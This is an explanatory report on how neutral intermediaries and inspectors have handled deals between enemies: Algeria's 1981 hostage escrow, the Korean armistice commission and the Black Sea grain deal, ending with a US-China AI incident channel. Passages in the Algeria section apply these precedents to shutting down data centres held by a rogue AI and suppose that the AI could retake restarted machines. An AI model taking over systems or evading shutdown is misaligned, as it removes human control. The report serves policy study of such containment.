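Domei announced early that morning, Washington time, that an acceptance was coming, but Washington waited for the official text. Truman made his announcement at 7 p.m. According to the Truman Library (1945), the message he read out began with a Swiss statement that the Japanese minister had handed over the text at 20:10 Swiss time for delivery to the four Allied governments.

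### The contacts that failed

Japanese diplomats and officers had tried for months to start peace talks through neutral countries. In April, high-ranking Japanese officials gave their views to the Swedish minister in Tokyo, Widar Bagge. *The Minister in Sweden (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reports that the Swedish foreign office thought the officials expected Bagge to pass these views on to the British and Americans. The Swedes did so, but the officials had made no offer that anybody could accept.

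In May the Japanese military attaché in Stockholm, Major General Makoto Onodera, tried to reach the Swedish royal family through a contact, who spoke to the personal secretary of Prince Carl, the king's brother. According to Johnson, the secretary later replied that the prince, as head of the Swedish Red Cross, could not take part in political affairs but planned to put the question to the king. Onodera was still trying to meet the prince in July.

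Several Japanese in Switzerland tried to reach Allen Dulles of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency. Yoshiro Fujimura, a naval representative in Bern, went through a German businessman. Two Japanese officials at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel went through Per Jacobsson, a Swedish economist who worked there. The two officials claimed the support of Kase and the former military attaché.

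Dulles kept asking whether Tokyo had authorised the approaches. He told Jacobsson in July that he had to treat them as "peace feelers" unless he had conclusive evidence that they came from a fully empowered official. Joseph Grew, the under secretary of state, had said publicly on 10 July that nobody making such approaches had shown authority to speak for the Japanese government. The officials in Basel seem to have understood the problem, because they asked what form of authorisation the Americans would require.

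Fujimura sent seven long telegrams to Tokyo urging peace, but his superiors told him to keep his contacts and take no initiative without orders. When Kase reported on the talks, the foreign minister replied, "Is that all you have to say?", which Kase took as encouragement.

Tokyo was also suspicious, and warned Fujimura in May that the contact might be an enemy trap. He and his colleagues apparently added to this suspicion by implying in their telegrams that Dulles had started the contact.

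Even an envoy with proper credentials would have had no offer to deliver, because the United States wanted unconditional surrender and Japan's leaders had not agreed to any surrender. Jacobsson believed that these contacts persuaded Tokyo to send its final answer through Bern, but according to the CIA's notes, Tokyo paid little attention to the telegrams from Switzerland.

Kase took part in both the unofficial contacts and the surrender. In May, Dulles heard from a German that Kase wanted peace, and Washington did not respond. In August, Kase delivered a note from his government to the Swiss foreign ministry, and the Allies sent a reply the next day. The Swiss could not give him authority that Tokyo had withheld, but once he had it, they could confirm that Japan's accredited minister had delivered this text as his government's own. The confirmation took extra hours, which both sides accepted,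 and Tokyo took days to make its decision.

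## How did Algeria guarantee the 1981 bargain between Iran and the United States?

Algeria had a harder job in the winter of 1980–81 than the Swiss had in 1945, when they only had to deliver notes and confirm who had sent them. Iran and the United States each held something the other wanted, and neither would hand it over first. Iran held 52 Americans from the embassy that Iranian students had seized on 4 November 1979. The United States held Iranian gold, securities and bank deposits, which President Carter had frozen ten days after the seizure.

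Iran and the United States were not at war, though eight Americans had died in a failed rescue mission in the Iranian desert in April 1980. Iran had been at war with Iraq since that September and needed money.

Mark Feldman, a State Department lawyer, recalls in ADST's *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (2022) that the frozen assets came to around $9 billion. In September 1980 Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, said that for the hostages to be released, the United States had to return the late Shah's wealth, cancel American claims, release the assets, and promise not to interfere in Iran. On 3 November Algeria told Washington that Iran would negotiate on that basis, with Algeria as the intermediary. In December Iran demanded a deposit of $24 billion, including $10 billion for the Shah's wealth. The Americans ignored the figure and kept negotiating.

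Iran would not speak to any American directly. The Algerians worked in French, so each American proposal went from English into French and then Persian, and each reply came back the same way. The Algerians also influenced the texts. Feldman and a colleague wrote a 25-page draft on settling financial claims, and his superiors asked for something much shorter before the Algerians saw it. The Algerians then told him that the Iranians could not cope with eight pages of legal language, and the final text is about three and a half pages long. According to Time's *Hostage Breakthrough*, officials in Tehran described American proposals as Algerian, presumably so that Iranians would accept them more easily.

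### Separate promises to Algeria

A joint treaty would not have solved the problem of trust. In early January, Tehran radio complained that Washington was offering only the president's signature as a guarantee, and said Iran could accept neither Carter's nor that of Ronald Reagan, who was due to replace him on 20 January. The Congressional Research Service's *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (1981), a chronology compiled from unverified press reports, records both the complaint and Reagan's later offer to sign alongside Carter.

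Under the solution, known as the Algiers Accords, Algeria issued the two main documents in its own name. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) states, on the basis of "formal adherences" received from each country, that Iran and the United States have made "interdependent commitments". The second declaration, on claims, took effect once both governments had notified Algeria of their adherence. Iran and the United States were therefore bound to each other without signing a treaty together. This let Iran's chief negotiator, Behzad Nabavi, tell Iranian listeners on 19 January that Iran would sign an agreement with Algeria but not with the United States.

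Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi, did sign an agreement with the US government. The other parties to this escrow agreement of 20 January were the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Algeria's central bank, and it took effect only when all four had signed. A technical banking agreement was probably easier to defend in Tehran than a treaty.

Algeria promised to certify what had happened and to give the payment instructions that followed. Some Iranian officials called it a guarantor, but it did not promise to pay if either side defaulted, and its central bank accepted no liability if the assets lost value.

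### The escrow

The arrangement had five steps:

1. The United States moved Iranian assets from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the overseas branches of American banks to the Bank of England, which held them in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. Once the total reached $7.955 billion, the Bank of England told Algeria's central bank, which notified the three governments. The total included about 1.63 million ounces of gold, valued at $939.7 million.
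3. Iran then had to bring about the hostages' safe departure immediately.
4. The Algerian government certified in writing to its central bank that all 52 people on a list supplied by Washington had left Iran.
5. Algeria's central bank told the Bank of England to pay out the money.

This let each government say that the other had gone first. In *Remarks Announcing United States-Iran Agreement for Release of the Hostages*, Carter (1981) told Americans that the money would follow the hostages' release, while Nabavi told Iranians that the money would come first. Both were right, because the United States had to give up control of the money before the hostages left, but Iran could not collect it until they had gone.

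London was a sensible place to keep the money. Time magazine expected Iran to trust the Bank of England because the Bank had loudly protested against the freeze.

Until Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran, either side could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If Iran withdrew, the assets would go back to the United States. If the United States withdrew but the hostages left within the 72 hours, Iran would still get the benefit of the money. The United States therefore could not cancel the payment just as the hostages were leaving.

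The accords divided the money as follows:

| Money | Amount | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to Iran from banking groups with American members | $3.667 billion | New York Federal Reserve, to repay the lenders |
| Other bank debts and disputed interest | $1.418 billion | Stayed in escrow until the banks and Iran agreed or an arbitrator decided |
| The rest of the $7.955 billion | About $2.87 billion | Bank Markazi |
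| Iranian deposits in banks inside the United States | Over $2 billion | Half to Iran and half to a security account, until the account held $1 billion |

Almost two-thirds of the money in London therefore went to the banks or was set aside for their claims. Iran's president, Abolhassan Bani Sadr, said he had been left out of the negotiations, and his newspaper complained that the United States had "duped" Iran.

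The deposits inside the United States took longer to move because American companies had obtained court orders against them. In July 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to cancel those orders, and the deposits' holders then transferred more than $2 billion to the Federal Reserve, according to the Reagan Library (1981).

The security account existed to pay Americans who won claims against Iran. Until every award had been paid, Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. A new Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague would decide the claims. Iran and the United States each appointed three of its nine members, and those six chose the other three. Feldman wanted the tribunal to work even if Iran never appeared, so a majority could decide cases and winners could enforce awards against either government in any country's courts. The hostages could not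 claim compensation from Iran, which Feldman describes as a concession made to free them.

Settling the money took years. The United States returned about $454 million to Iran in 1987 after a tribunal decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Return $454 Million in Iran Funds*. In a case document published by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (2021), the United States asks the tribunal to order Iran to restore the security account to $500 million. An escrow agent can withhold money it already holds, but it may be unable to make a state deposit more.

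### The last two days

All times here are Washington time, which was eight and a half hours behind Tehran. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, signed the agreement for the United States in Algiers at around 4 a.m. on Monday 19 January. Carter announced it within the hour.

At about 10 a.m. journalists learned that the Bank of England lacked a certificate from Bank Markazi approving the escrow arrangement. Reports differed on whether the certificate was missing or unsigned. Night was falling in Tehran, where the airport was blacked out because of the war with Iraq.

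A more serious dispute arose that afternoon. Nabavi complained about an 11-page appendix on the banking arrangements, which he said American banks had added at the last minute to make Iran give up its claims to anything beyond the $8 billion. American bankers replied that the appendix was part of the original package and that Iran's representatives in London had already accepted it. Nabavi and his colleagues may never have seen it or may have read it only quickly. Algerian diplomats in Tehran eventually persuaded them that it would not harm Iran.

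Meanwhile, banks were sending their transfer instructions by telex, with codes to prove that each was genuine, but some of the codes had not come through properly. The banks, including the New York Federal Reserve, hesitated to move billions of dollars without them. At about 2 a.m. on Tuesday, Feldman heard Carter tell the Federal Reserve's worried lawyer to take a nap while he dealt with the problem. The treasury secretary, William Miller, apparently then made the calls that got the money moving.

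The parties signed the escrow documents at 6:18 a.m., according to the White House Historical Association, and the Bank of England certified that it held $7.977 billion, slightly more than it needed. At 8:04 Algeria confirmed that the certification was complete and that it was informing Iran.

Iran was now supposed to release the hostages immediately, but the planes did not leave Tehran for more than four hours. Reagan took the oath of office shortly before noon, and the first plane took off about half an hour later. Time's *Iran Hostages* attributed the delay to a wish to insult Carter. Washington could not use the escrow to respond quickly, because getting its money back would have taken three days.

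The planes left Iranian airspace at about 2 p.m., and that evening in Algiers the Algerian foreign minister formally handed the former hostages over to Christopher.

### Why it worked

The hostages' departure was easy to observe and hard to dispute, although published take-off times vary by about a quarter of an hour. The Algerians could count the hostages against a list. Six Algerian doctors had also examined them in Tehran, partly so that Iran could answer later accusations of mistreatment.

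Money was easy to hold and divide, so the parties set aside $1.418 billion for bank debts and argued about it later. If they had needed to settle every debt first, the hostages might have stayed in Tehran for months. The United States also had the unusual advantage of paying with Iran's own property. Carter could give up billions of dollars without asking Congress for any of it or, in Feldman's view, paying a ransom.

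Both sides needed Algeria because Iran refused direct talks, and they still needed it after the planes had landed. The new Reagan administration put the accords under review and asked its lawyers whether it could reject them because they were made under duress. Remarks from Washington about respecting the accords worried the Algerian government, which asked for an explanation, according to a note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Algeria*. The administration approved the accords on 19 February.

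Reagan's inauguration set a deadline for the talks. On 14 January Nabavi urged Iran's parliament to approve arbitration of the financial claims, arguing that Reagan would bring new demands and prolong the talks by three or four months. At the last moment the parliament insisted on excluding claims under contracts that reserved disputes for Iranian courts. Feldman and the other Americans did not know how many such contracts there were, but they accepted the change because they had no time left to fight it.

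### Could a neutral hold a shutdown?

The legal form used in Algiers would suit two warring states that agree to each switch off the data centres where a rogue AI is running. A neutral could issue a short declaration, and each government could notify the neutral that it adhered, without signing anything with its enemy. The two states would do best to agree on the wording in peacetime. Feldman and his colleague began drafting in June 1980, months before Iran was willing to negotiate, and the talks through Algeria still lasted 11 weeks.

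The escrow would work less well for an agreement to shut down data centres. Once the hostages had left Iranian airspace, Iran could not take them back, so Algeria had to certify only one event. But an army could switch a data centre back on an hour after a neutral intermediary certified that it was off, and the building could not be held in a third country, as Iran's money was held in London.

In place of the data centre, each government could deposit a bond with the neutral, and would lose it if the neutral found that it had restarted its machines early. States at war may already have frozen some of each other's assets, which could fund the bonds. But a government would probably sacrifice almost any bond if it thought that restarting a data centre would prevent a defeat. Iran wanted its money partly because it was fighting a war, and a belligerent might value its computers for the same reason.

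Hardware would be a closer substitute for the gold. Each side could remove essential parts from its machines and send them to the neutral, which could count them and return them once both sides agreed that the danger was over. This would work only if the parts were scarce, because an army with spares could fit new ones. A copy of the AI's software or passwords would be a poor deposit, since the owner could keep another copy. Shipping parts out of a war zone would take time, so each side would have to shut its machines down first. The deposit would then make it harder to turn them back on.

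A more modest arrangement, modeled on the 72-hour clause, could have each side promise to notify the neutral a fixed time before restarting any machines, so that the other would not be caught off guard. That might be enough at first, because neither would gain much by restarting machines that the AI could take over again. A side would be tempted to cheat later, when it believed that its own machines were free of the AI and its enemy's were not. Switching off a few machines at a time on each side would reduce what either could lose if the other cheated, but the neutral would still have to find out whether the machines had stayed off.

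## How have inspectors checked enemies' claims in Korea and the Black Sea?

Algeria only had to check that 52 people had left Iran. Most promises between enemies are harder to check, because a side can keep them one week and break them the next. In Korea after 1953, neutral officers watched ports to see whether either army was bringing in new weapons. In the Black Sea, Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN inspectors searched cargo ships together while Russia and Ukraine were still fighting. The Korean inspections lasted a little under three years, and the Black Sea inspections just under one.

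### The Korean commission

The armistice of 27 July 1953 stopped the fighting between the United Nations Command (UNC), the American-led force defending South Korea, and the North Korean and Chinese armies. Each side had reason to fear that the other would use the pause to rearm. Paragraph 13 of the *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953), reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, therefore banned reinforcements. A side could rotate soldiers one for one, up to 35,000 a month. It could replace lost or worn-out aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition piece for piece with items of the same type and effectiveness. Everything had to pass through ten named ports of entry, five in each half of the country, and each side had to report what it brought in.

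The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission's (NNSC) job was to check those reports. The UNC named Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the North Koreans and Chinese named Poland and Czechoslovakia. The agreement defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not taken part in the war, so the two communist states qualified.

This was Switzerland's first military peace mission abroad. The Swiss Armed Forces (2023) put the planned contingent at about 150, while Dodis' *Beginning of the Corea mission 1953* gives a figure of almost 100 at the start. The Swiss foreign minister argued that the country should join international peace efforts where its neutrality allowed.

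The NNSC had twenty inspection teams. Ten were stationed at the ports of entry, and ten mobile teams were held in reserve to look into reported violations elsewhere. Each team had at least four officers, half from each pair of neutrals, and could split into sub-teams of two with one officer from each camp.

Suppose the UNC heard that the North was unloading fighter aircraft at an airfield that was not a port of entry. Its senior officer on the Military Armistice Commission, a joint body of five officers from each side, could ask the NNSC to send a mobile team. The team would report to the NNSC, which would evaluate the report and send its findings to the joint commission. The joint commission would then try to negotiate a settlement.

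Officers from opposing camps had to agree at all three levels. The team reported as a whole. If a Swede had seen the aircraft and a Pole had not, each could write his own report, but the NNSC could treat these reports only as "information". The NNSC's four members could act whenever equal numbers from the two camps were present, and nobody had a casting vote. The joint commission had no chairman either. One pair of officers friendly to the accused side could therefore prevent a finding against it.

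The inspectors also depended on the armies they were checking. Each commander supplied drivers, interpreters and communications staff in his own territory, and the teams travelled on agreed routes. The inspectors could look at weapons closely enough to see that no extra ones were coming in, but the agreement did not authorise them to examine secret designs. An army would surely ask for a similar limit before letting anyone inspect its AI systems.

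The drafters made the joint commission a standing channel for messages between the opposing commanders, as well as a way for the two armies to accuse each other. Relaying messages required no inspection, and the commanders could still communicate in other ways.

### Obstruction on both sides

The mobile teams soon disbanded, according to Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*, a Czech history of the mission. It also cites internal reports that North Korea obstructed the inspectors by giving them false information and too little help.

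Fritz Real, who led the Swiss delegation from February to September 1956, saw more serious restrictions in the South. His final report, *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (2023), which Swiss archivists published decades later, is a gloomy account of inspections carried out as a formality. Only six teams remained by then, three on each side. Both armies announced their shipments in advance, so the inspections were losing what little surprise they had once had.

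In the southern ports, the UNC had handed much of the work to South Korean military and civilian services, and it restricted the inspectors' movements to avoid incidents with South Koreans. It proposed that they sometimes inspect from a helicopter instead of on the ground. Real accepted this in principle as an exception, but wrote that conditions in the South were hardly compatible with the wording or the purpose of the armistice.

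Real and the Czech history each criticise the side that nominated their own country. That makes both accounts more believable than the two armies' accusations against each other, and it suggests that neither army was really letting the inspectors do their job.

The neutrals also spent effort on keeping up appearances. In the South, teams often checked small shipments from the paperwork alone, as the NNSC's own instructions allowed. In the North, the Poles and Czechs insisted on seeing every announced shipment. Real suspected that they were collecting evidence that northern inspections were more effective, so he told the Swiss officers there to use the paper method as well. The Poles and Czechs resisted and then gave in, and the northern inspections became less thorough.

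The Poles and Czechs hardly ever complained about the restrictions in the South, although these would have made good propaganda. Real thought they wanted to preserve the commission no matter what.

### The inspectors leave

On 5 May 1956 Washington told its Korean War allies that they should soon take steps to abolish the NNSC, according to *Korean Truce Supervision*, a newspaper report of the time in Papers Past. On 31 May Major General Robert Gard, the UNC's senior officer on the joint commission, announced that the UNC was provisionally suspending the NNSC's work in South Korea.

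As a compromise, the communist side proposed that the teams withdraw temporarily but that it could still have inspectors sent south from time to time. Gard rejected this on 4 June, as Papers Past's *Expulsion in Korea* reports. The next day, at Swiss urging, the NNSC proposed that the two sides at least agree on the terms of the withdrawal, but they could not.

Late on 8 June a short letter from Gard reached the NNSC's headquarters. The suspension would take effect the following day, and the teams had to leave the three southern ports. The four members met in a hurry and, some time after midnight, voted unanimously to recall every team in North and South Korea. Real protested the UNC's discourtesy. The Swedish member said nothing critical, on his government's instructions.

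Real thought the UNC had several motives. It had long accused the North of smuggling in war material, and it worried about the military balance. President Syngman Rhee's government in Seoul hated the commission, and there were threats of new demonstrations against the inspectors. Swiss and Swedish diplomats were already trying to have the fixed teams abolished, but too slowly for Washington. Real also noted that most of the UNC's specific charges against the Polish and Czech members dated from 1953 to the summer of 1955, so they do not explain very well why it acted in June 1956.

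The military motive seems the strongest. The U.S. Department of State's document collection *U.S. Efforts to Secure the Withdrawal of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission* groups the campaign against the inspectors with the question of bringing advanced weapons into Korea.

Paragraph 62 of the armistice permits "mutually acceptable amendments and additions", according to VoterVoice's *Armistice Negotiations*. But the UNC had acted alone, and the Poles and Czechs called the suspension illegal. Real replied, in effect, that the NNSC had neither the authority nor the evidence to say whether its own expulsion was legal. The commission had also been unable to rule on smuggled weapons.

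After that, the NNSC stayed in the demilitarised zone and compiled statistics from the reports both armies still sent, with no counts of its own to check them against. Real feared that the UNC would next drop the ban on new weapons, which would turn this desk work into "a pure farce". He thought Switzerland could hardly stay under those conditions and keep its self-respect.

On 21 June 1957 the UNC told the other side that it no longer considered itself bound by the arms clause, citing the North's violations. American nuclear weapons arrived in South Korea in January 1958, but the Swiss stayed.

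### The commission today

Poland and Czechoslovakia kept their officers on the northern side until the 1990s. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, North Korea refused to accept the Czech Republic as its successor on the commission, and in 1995 it made the Polish delegation leave. By then neither country was communist, and North Korea presumably saw little reason to host officers who no longer favoured it.

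Five Swiss and five Swedish officers served at Panmunjom in 2023, all south of the demarcation line, according to the Swiss Armed Forces. They inspected guard posts and weapon positions, observed military exercises in the South and investigated suspected ceasefire violations.

These officers work closely with the UNC. The commission's envoys attend a monthly meeting between ambassadors and the UNC in Seoul, according to DVIDS's *UNC Commander holds first Ambassador Roundtable of 2026* (2026). *United Nations Command Hosts February Ambassador Roundtable in Seoul* (Culley, 2026) reports that the UNC briefed them at the February meeting on its upcoming exercise, Freedom Shield. Outsiders who watch an exercise can still show that one army is doing what it says. But the commission can no longer compare what the two sides do, which was why it had nominees from both.

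The Swiss, at least, look unlikely to return to the North. In November 2026 North Korea closed a month-old Swiss diplomatic office in Pyongyang and gave its head 48 hours to leave, according to Kim and Kim's *What to know about North Korean move to shut down Swiss diplomatic office*. Switzerland had put sanctions on a North Korean youth camp over the alleged transfer of Ukrainian children.

### The grain deal

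Russia's invasion in February 2022 stopped commercial shipping from Ukraine's Black Sea ports. Ukraine wanted to export its grain, and Russia wanted to be sure that ships collecting it did not bring in weapons. On 22 July, in Istanbul, they agreed on inspections.

Ukraine and Russia apparently signed separate copies of the agreement instead of a joint document, according to PA-X, a database of peace agreements. Captions in the United Nations' *Beacon on the Black Sea* describe separate signings by Ukraine's infrastructure minister and Russia's defence minister, each with the Turkish defence minister and the UN Secretary-General. Iran and the United States had used a similar arrangement in Algiers.

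Russia also got a memorandum with the UN on its own food and fertiliser exports. Maritime Cyprus' *Black Sea Grain initiative* describes the agreements as a package.

Under the United Nations' *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports*, the parties promised not to attack the merchant ships or port facilities involved. A Joint Coordination Centre (JCC) in Istanbul, staffed by officials from Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and the UN, would run the scheme. The deal would last 120 days and renew automatically for the same period unless a party gave notice that it wanted to end or change it.

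### One ship through the centre

The *Razoni* left Odesa on 1 August with more than 26,000 tons of Ukrainian food and anchored off Istanbul the next evening. On the morning of 3 August, Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN officials went aboard together and spent three hours checking the crew and cargo against what the Joint Coordination Centre had learned before the ship sailed. Everything matched, and they cleared the ship for Lebanon, according to IMO's *Black Sea Grain Initiative Joint Coordination Centre* (2022), a notice from the UN's shipping agency.

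This was twelve days after the signing. In 1962 the ICRC spent about as long arranging inspections of ships bound for Cuba, but it never put an inspector aboard one.

The *Razoni* was already in port when the deal began, so it needed only the outbound check. Later ships went through the whole cycle, which the Joint Coordination Centre's *Procedures for Merchant Vessels* lays out:

1. The ship sends its details and crew list to the Ukrainian port authorities at least 44 hours before it reaches the inspection area near Istanbul. Ukraine then sends the JCC its plan for arriving ships.
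2. A joint team boards the ship and confirms that its holds are empty. Ships may bring no cargo into Ukraine.
3. The ship crosses the Black Sea by day in a corridor 111 nautical miles long and three wide. It broadcasts its position throughout, and no military ship, aircraft or drone may come within ten nautical miles.
4. It loads at one of three Ukrainian ports. Ukraine sends its list of departures to the JCC by noon for the following day, and the JCC returns the approved list by four o'clock.
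5. The ship comes back to the inspection area, and a joint team checks the crew and cargo again before letting it leave.

The JCC could refuse clearance on a few stated grounds, mainly false information, unauthorised cargo or people, or a failure to broadcast the ship's position. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions*, it did not assess insurance or judge whether ships met other international rules. In principle, this narrow task gave inspectors less to argue about.

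The JCC also relayed each ship's movements to the Russian, Ukrainian and Turkish officials, who passed them to their own armed forces and then confirmed that the military units in the area knew the ship was coming. The two armies at war were therefore getting the same information, usually about several ships a day.

### Inspections slow down

The monthly figures come from two United Nations updates, issued in June and July (United Nations, 2023; United Nations, 2023). Each inspection covers one ship in one direction.

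| Month | Completed inspections per day | Ships leaving Ukraine | Exports (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 4.1 | 63 | 1.57 |
| September | 10.4 | 178 | 3.91 |
| October | 10.6 | 180 | 4.24 |
| November | 7.3 | 85 | 2.61 |
| December | 6.5 | 106 | 3.74 |
| January 2023 | 5.6 | 78 | 3.02 |
| February | 5.3 | 83 | 3.39 |
| March | 5.6 | 88 | 3.93 |
| April | 4.0 | 64 | 2.79 |
| May | 3.1 | 33 | 1.33 |
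| June | 2.0 | 38 | 2.02 |
| July, to the 14th | 0.8 | 7 | 0.25 |

In all, ships made 1,003 voyages from the three ports and carried 32.8 million tonnes of food.

Delays began while inspections were at their fastest. In the autumn of 2022 ships were waiting nine days on average, and clearing the backlog would have taken 25 inspections a day, according to Lloyd's List's *Grain corridor requires 25 daily inspections to solve ship backlog*. The JCC blamed growing demand for the scheme and problems with documents.

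Exporters adapted to slower inspections by using bigger ships, so that each inspection covered more cargo. Between October and March, the number of inspections per day fell by almost half, but exports fell by only about 7% because the average cargo grew from roughly 24,000 to 45,000 tonnes. In April, the number of ships fell too far for larger cargoes to make up the difference.

The time inspectors needed aboard each ship does not look like the main limit on inspections. Kaikoumu's *Joint Coordination Centre for the Black Sea Grain Initiative*, an undated copy of the JCC's questions and answers, apparently from early 2023, reports that three teams together completed 5.3 inspections a day, or fewer than two per team. The average inspection in February took two hours and twelve minutes, yet ships were waiting 21 days between application and inspection.

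### Russia leaves and comes back

On 29 October 2022 Russia suspended its participation after drones attacked its fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The UN, Turkey and Ukraine kept ships sailing without it, and Turkish and UN inspectors cleared outbound ships by themselves. Russia returned on 2 November, saying Ukraine had given written guarantees not to use the corridor for military purposes.

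Russia had been absent for four days, during which it could not hold up any inspections. The others were betting that Russia would not attack the ships, and owners and insurers might not have accepted that risk for long. Still, Russia turned out to have more influence over the traffic when it took part in the inspections than when it stayed away.

All parties renewed the deal in November for another 120 days. Russia agreed to only 60 days in March and another 60 in May, according to UN News' *One year of the Black Sea Initiative* (2023). The shorter terms gave Russia more frequent chances to bargain.

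Russia was unhappy about its own exports. The National's *Problems with Black Sea grain deal leads to drop in global food supply* (2023) reports that the West had not sanctioned Russian food or fertiliser, but that restrictions on banking and payments were affecting sales. BlackSeaNews' *The grain corridor in the Black Sea in April-May 2023* reports that on 13 April 2023 Russia gave the UN a detailed list of sanctions it wanted lifted in return for staying in the deal. This Ukrainian monitor calls the list an ultimatum that Moscow must have known the UN could not satisfy. That is a partisan reading of Russia's motives, but the UN had no power to lift Western sanctions.

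Russia also wanted to export ammonia, a raw material for fertiliser, through a pipeline to the port of Yuzhny, but none moved. From 29 April no ship could go to Yuzhny under the deal, and Russia told the JCC it would limit registrations for the port as long as the ammonia was not exported, according to 3tres3's *Continuous slowdown of the implementation of the Black Sea Initiative* (2023), a reprint of a UN statement.

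The United Nations' *Update from the Office of the UN Coordinator* (2023) cites a Ukrainian count of 62 ships waiting to go to Ukraine on 8 May. BlackSeaNews found that no ships arrived at the Odesa ports from 9 to 20 May, the longest gap since the deal began. Later that month the number of inspection teams fell from three to two, according to a UN spokesman cited in UkrAgroConsult's *United Nations expresses concern about slowdown of Black Sea grain exports*. Inspections also took longer. Only one in ten lasted more than three hours in January, but more than half did in May, and by July the average was four hours and twelve minutes.

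The UN could do little about this. When asked why it didn't demand more inspections, it said the parties had to set the pace by consensus. Its statements named Russia as the cause of the limit at Yuzhny but were more careful about assigning blame for the rest. BlackSeaNews was blunter, blaming the decline on "trumped-up hindrances" in *Ukrainian Black Sea Corridor as Russia's Key Military Target. Part 5*. Given the demands Russia was making at the time, deliberate delay is the most likely explanation for most of the slowdown after March, though the end of the grain season may account for part of it.

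Ukraine would have shipped about 5.7 million more tonnes from April through June if exports had stayed at the March level. The JCC approved no new ships after 27 June. When Russia ended the deal on 17 July, the only ship still using the corridor was the *TQ Samsun*, which had been loading in Odesa two days earlier. Another 29 ships had applied and were waiting in Turkish waters. Russia's delays had therefore stopped nearly all the traffic before it formally left the deal.

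### Two designs

| | Korea | Black Sea |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Officers from two neutrals chosen by each side | Russians, Ukrainians, Turks and UN staff |
| What they checked | Troops and weapons entering either half of Korea | Cargo and people on ships using three Ukrainian ports |
| Where | Ports inside each belligerent's territory | An anchorage in Turkey |
| Who could block a result | Either pair of neutrals, or the army running the port | Any party, by withholding approval |
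| How it ended | One side suspended it on its own authority | One side declined to renew it |

The Korean inspections were supposed to be impartial, but each side chose inspectors from countries friendly to it. In the Black Sea, the JCC instead put the belligerents themselves on the inspection teams. This probably made the results easier to believe, since a Russian officer who had looked into an empty hold could tell Moscow that it was empty. Moscow would have trusted a Swiss officer less in 2022, when Russia was refusing to let Switzerland represent Ukraine.

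Geography also made the JCC's work easier. Ships bound for Odesa from the Mediterranean have to pass Istanbul, so inspectors in one place could see nearly everything they needed to. In Korea, a side that wanted to smuggle could avoid the ten ports, and North Korea had a long land border with China. Turkey, which had its own reasons to mediate, could also guarantee inspectors access to the anchorage, whereas no third country controlled the harbours at Pusan or Hungnam.

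The Korean rules applied equally to both armies, while the JCC inspected only Ukraine's trade. Russia was supposed to benefit through the separate memorandum, but much of that benefit depended on Western banks and governments that were not represented at the JCC in Istanbul. Russia could slow the ships to demand benefits that no one at the JCC was able to deliver.

The UNC lost little by leaving the inspection arrangement in 1956. It gave up access to three northern ports where, by its own account, inspectors were failing to catch violations, and it moved closer to bringing in the weapons it wanted. The North could no longer monitor the southern ports, but the inspectors it had relied on there could barely move.

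Russia may also have expected to lose little. In June 2023 its deputy foreign minister said the memorandum on Russian exports would stay in force if the grain deal ended, The National reports. Russia did lose its right to search the ships and its say over which ones could sail. Ukraine lost the promise of safe passage but opened its own corridor along the Romanian and Bulgarian coasts. Its ports handled just under 100 million tons in 2024, according to *How Ukraine secured passage for grain in the Black Sea*, by the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. That figure covers all cargo, so it isn't directly comparable with the 33 million tonnes of food shipped under the deal, but it leaves little doubt that Ukraine could ship goods without Russian inspectors.

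Inspection seems to last only while both sides get something from it. Ukraine still wanted the Black Sea deal in July 2023, but it ended when Russia withdrew. Korea fits this pattern less well, because both armies had been frustrating the inspectors well before inspections stopped in June 1956. Governments may put up with a useless inspection for a while because neither side wants the blame for ending it, which would explain why the Poles and Czechs were so patient.

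Delay did at least as much damage as open refusal. Nobody had to announce or defend a delay, and the other side could not easily bypass a member who still came to work. It might have helped if the JCC had automatically cleared any ship after a day unless an inspector gave one of the listed grounds for refusal, although Russia would probably not have agreed to such a rule. A shutdown agreement would need the opposite precaution. If data centres had to stay off until inspectors from both sides cleared them, a belligerent could keep its enemy's computers off by inspecting them slowly.

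## Would a direct US-China channel for AI incidents survive a war?

A government needs a neutral intermediary to pass on a warning only when it can't deliver the warning itself. On 25 September 2026 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. This could make a relay between them unnecessary, depending on how much of the channel exists and whether each government would keep answering the other if they went to war.

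### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. No second round followed under President Biden, but that November he and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports. In the spring of 2026, the hacking skills of Claude Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, caused alarm. When President Trump visited China in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

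The officials who handle trade between the US and China also took on the AI talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams discussed AI in September during trade consultations. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led this first round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. Bessent then said the two sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line" for AI safety incidents, according to *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), a Phoenix TV report.

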